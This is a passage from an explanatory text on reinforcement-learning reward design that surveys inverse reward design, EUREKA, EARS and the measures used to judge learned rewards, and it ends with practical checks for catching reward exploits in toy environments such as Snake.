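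Soft-TAC makes a wrong label less harmful. Suppose the model gives clip A a return 5 higher than clip B, but the label says B is better. The gradient from this label is 99% of its maximum with the usual Bradley–Terry fit, but less than a thousandth of its maximum with Soft-TAC and α = 1. However, a correct label also has little effect once the model gives the worse clip a much higher return. In three standard control tasks, agents trained on Soft-TAC rewards did at least as well as agents trained on rewards from the usual fit. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, Soft-TAC produced more distinct driving styles.

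### The written reward as evidence

Comparing rankings helps only with situations that appear in the episodes. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a method meant to handle situations the designer never considered. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. Her test maps contain no lava, so she doesn't think to penalise it. A robot that optimises her reward as written will drive through lava if that is the shortest way.

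Their method treats the written reward as evidence of what Alice wants in the environment she had in mind. It assumes that she is more likely to write a reward if the behaviour it produces there is good by her true standards:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return of the resulting behaviour)

The number β expresses how reliably she picks a good reward.

Suppose the robot on Alice's map can take six steps over dirt or four over grass, and each dirt step has a reward of −1. Alice can write only "avoid grass", which sends the robot over dirt, or "ignore grass", which sends it over grass. She writes "avoid grass". If the true reward for a grass step is −3, the dirt route returns −6 and the grass route −12, so with β = 1 she would write "avoid grass" with a probability of 0.998. If the true reward is −1, the grass route returns −4 and the probability is 0.12. A robot that initially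 considered both rewards equally likely should now be 89% sure that the reward for a grass step is −3.

The robot learns nothing about lava, because every return on Alice's map is the same whether a lava cell subtracts 0 points or 20. If the robot plans cautiously, it gives weight to the worse possibility. Crossing two lava cells might then lose it 40 points, while a four-step detour would lose it 4, so it takes the detour.

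In gridworld tests, this approach did substantially better than taking the reward literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested maps on which two sensors that had always agreed before now disagreed about where the target was. The cautious robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

The same caution would make the robot avoid a harmless carpet if Alice's maps contained none. The method also requires a lot of computation, because in principle the program has to work out what the robot would have done under every reward Alice could have written. It also assumes that the reward worked reasonably well in the environment she designed it for. In CoastRunners, the boat circled the lagoon on the same course the designers had chosen the reward for, so inverse reward design would have treated the circling as evidence of what they wanted.

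### One reward per environment

When a designer writes one reward for several environments, fixing the agent's behaviour in one often breaks it in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan let designers write a separate reward for each environment. A program then uses the method above to infer one reward that explains them all.

The reward values don't have to match across environments. On a map with grass and gravel, a designer might set grass to −1 and gravel to −3. On another with gravel and mud, she might set gravel to −1 and mud to −2. Although the two values for gravel differ, the resulting routes are compatible. They suggest that grass is better than gravel and gravel is better than mud, which gives the robot some guidance on a map with only grass and mud.

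Ratner and colleagues compared designing rewards for one environment at a time with designing a reward for all of them together. They tested 30 people on grid maps and 60 people on a simulated robot arm that had to keep its distance from a person and a vase. The participants, recruited online, used both methods, adjusting the reward's weights with sliders until the robot's path matched one on the screen. Separate design took 51% less time on average, and the resulting rewards led to 70% less regret, or lost return, in new environments.

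Part of the advantage might have come from the inference rather than the separate design, so Ratner and colleagues applied the same inference to the jointly designed rewards. This reduced regret, but separate design still did better.

In further experiments, separate design helped only under some conditions. With five types of terrain, it was clearly better when each map contained three or four of them, but the two methods did about equally well when each map contained two or all five. It saved a significant amount of time with five maps, but not with three, seven or nine. Separate design would probably help less in Hungry Thirsty, because all four combinations of hunger and thirst occur in every layout.

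The participants could see the correct path, which removes much of the difficulty. A real designer has to decide what the robot should do and notice when a path that looks fine is wrong.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can write reward functions as program code, which a designer can read like any other hard-coded reward. In *EUREKA*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated robot's environment and a short description of the task. The model wrote 16 reward functions. Their program trained an agent on each, then returned the best function to the model with a summary of how each reward term and the task metric had changed during training. The model then wrote 16 revisions, and the process ran for five rounds in all.

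The abstract reports that these rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. In the detailed results, that figure corresponds to 24 tasks, including ties. The learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which put the model at a disadvantage. But the program ran the whole search five times per task, so it could choose from up to 400 rewards.

Eureka automates the trial and error described by Booth and colleagues, but Ma and colleagues assume that a metric for success at the task already exists. The search keeps whichever reward scores best on that metric, which for Snake could be food eaten per game. If the metric has a loophole, a search through 400 rewards may well select one that leads the agent to exploit it.

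### EARS

Training hundreds of agents is impractical when each takes days or could cause damage. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) proposes a method called EARS that produces a reward without running the environment. Two copies of a language model, one acting as a stakeholder and the other as a facilitator, discuss what people might care about in the task. They turn each measurable aim into a short program, called a feature, and estimate the range of its total over an episode. For a pandemic, features might include the share of people who are critically ill and the strictness of the rules.

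The second stage sets the weights of these features. The program makes up episodes by drawing a random total for each feature, and a labeller chooses between two episodes at a time. One might have few critical cases under a long lockdown, and the other more cases under milder rules. The two episodes differ in at most two features, and the program selects the pairs whose ranking varies most across the weights that still seem possible.

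Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on three simulators from Pan and colleagues' study: pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic. These are much larger than toy environments. The pandemic simulator describes its state with 312 numbers, and an insulin episode lasts 5,760 steps. For each simulator, the researchers chose two hidden rewards and measured with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient how well EARS recovered them. For comparison, a language model wrote a reward directly from the same description of the aims. One description was of the kind a careful person might write, and the other was far more detailed. The table covers four of the six hidden rewards:

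| Hidden reward | Direct, ordinary description | EARS, ordinary description | Direct, detailed description | EARS, detailed description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic: illness, strictness, changes of rules | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin: health risk and dose | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin: cost of treatment | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic: average speed | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

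The other two rewards were harder. From the detailed descriptions, EARS scored only 0.32 on a pandemic reward with an added political penalty and 0.20 on a traffic reward that included safe distances. It still beat direct writing on both, but with the ordinary description it did worse than direct writing on the traffic reward.

A very detailed description often didn't improve the directly written reward. For the health-risk reward, the score was 0.16 with no description of the aims, 0.27 with the ordinary description and 0.21 with the detailed one. Each condition had only three runs, so these differences are well within the noise. Detail seemed to help when the hidden reward was as simple as average speed, where the scores were 0.67, 0.94 and 1.00 in the same order.

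The political penalty suggests why a written description may not be enough. It applies when the government tightens the rules while infections are very low. If nobody is infected, the agent loses 10 points for a single tightening, as many as for 100 steps of the strictest lockdown. The detailed description gave the penalty's weight relative to critical illness but not its formula. A model that gets this formula wrong can rank many episodes badly even if it gets every other term right.

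The labels behind the table came from a language model that had read the description. In another test, the labels came from the hidden reward itself, and EARS scored between 0.71 and 0.94 on the pandemic and insulin rewards. That test is flawed because the program that translated the hidden reward into labels was fitted to the same episodes later used for the test. No person judged any of the made-up episodes, and people may find it hard to compare episodes that couldn't happen.

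A more serious limitation is that the researchers didn't train agents on the rewards. They took the test episodes from agents trained on the hidden reward, so these episodes are unlikely to include the tricks an agent would learn from a flawed substitute reward. Tien and colleagues' feeding robot failed by learning such tricks, although its reward model had done well on the test comparisons.

### Why measures of a learned reward mislead

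Other common measures have problems too. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) reviews the measures researchers use when they know the true reward. One group compares the weights of the learned reward with the true weights, for example by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The other group takes the behaviour that the learned reward produces and compares its return under the true reward with the best possible return.

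In one example, a vehicle's reward depends on the length of its path and how jerky the ride is. The true weights are both 0.5. Estimate A is 0.4 and 0.6, and estimate B is 0.6 and 0.4, so each has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the true weights.

| | Best possible return | Return with A | Return with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First destination | −5.84 | −5.92 | −6.36 |
| Second destination | −3.39 | −3.56 | −3.39 |

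The two estimates have the same cosine, although A is better for the first destination and B for the second. A designer who compared returns only at the first destination would choose A, which is the wrong choice for the second. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that the loss of return can be arbitrarily large even when the cosine is just below 1, and that an estimate that does well in one environment can do arbitrarily badly in another.

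Snake has an even clearer example. The baseline reward is +10 for food and −10 for death, and a variant adds −0.2 for every other step. The cosine similarity between the two sets of weights is 0.9999, but at γ = 0.99, a snake that can't find food should circle forever under the baseline and die at once under the variant.

In experiments with randomly chosen weights on three robot tasks, the average correlation between the cosine and the return was only 0.41 to 0.45. Returns in one environment predicted returns in another moderately well on two tasks (0.44 and 0.48) and much better on the third (0.80). The experiments don't show how often such measures have misled researchers in published work.

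### Checks for a toy project

In a toy environment, a designer can check a reward more directly. The easiest way is to write a few simple policies by hand and add up their returns before training anything, as Osei did for her cleaning robot. For Snake, the policies could be heading for the food, circling in a corner, circling next to the food and hitting the nearest wall. The sums should use the same discount factor as the training. The designer should also work out how high the risk of death must be before going for food lowers the expected return. The reward is misspecified if an unintended policy earns the highest return, but even if the intended policy does, the reward may still favour an exploit that nobody thought of.

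If the environment is small enough, value iteration finds such cheats without designers having to imagine them. Hungry Thirsty on the 4 × 4 grid has only 64 states per layout, because the agent can be hungry or not, and thirsty or not, in each of 16 positions. Snake on a 10 × 10 board has about 94,000 states when the snake is three cells long. A laptop can handle that many, but each additional body cell at first more than doubles the number.

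A designer can test a reward on a smaller board, though this may hide a flaw in it. In the Stable Baselines tutorial, a snake that left one apple for the next lost about 4,900 in distance reward on average. On a board a quarter as wide, the loss would be roughly a sixteenth of that, or 300. An apple reward of 1,000 would therefore exceed the loss on the small board but not on the full-sized one.

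The program should also list every optimal action, not just the first it finds, because in the boat race going back and forth scored exactly as well as racing. Value iteration can't show whether an agent will learn the optimal policy, so the designer also has to train an agent and compare its policy with the optimal one, as Jueng did.

During training, the program should record the task metric separately from the reward. If the reward rises while the metric falls, the reward is almost certainly at fault. If both stay low, exploration may have failed instead. The record can't reveal a fault in the metric, and the metric isn't an independent check if the designer has used it to choose among many rewards, as Eureka does. Watching some complete games helps with both problems, but only if the fault is visible.

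Testing on varied layouts catches rewards that work only where the designer tried them, but a few random layouts are a weak test. Food and water lie in opposite corners in a third of Hungry Thirsty's layouts, so a designer who tries five random layouts has a 13% chance of missing all of these. Deliberately choosing layouts with the longest distances and most crowded boards is safer. Even then, the test covers only what the environment can generate, which in the case of Alice's maps would never have included lava.

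Before sharing a reward, a designer should also train with a second algorithm and another learning rate, since Booth and colleagues found that rankings of rewards barely carry over from one setting to another. Changing the discount factor also means redoing the calculations. If all the agents do badly, the reward may still be correct but hard to learn from. Agents that all do well may be too weak to find a flaw in the reward, as the small networks in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulator were. It is therefore worth training at least one agent with a larger network, and another for much longer than the task seems to need.
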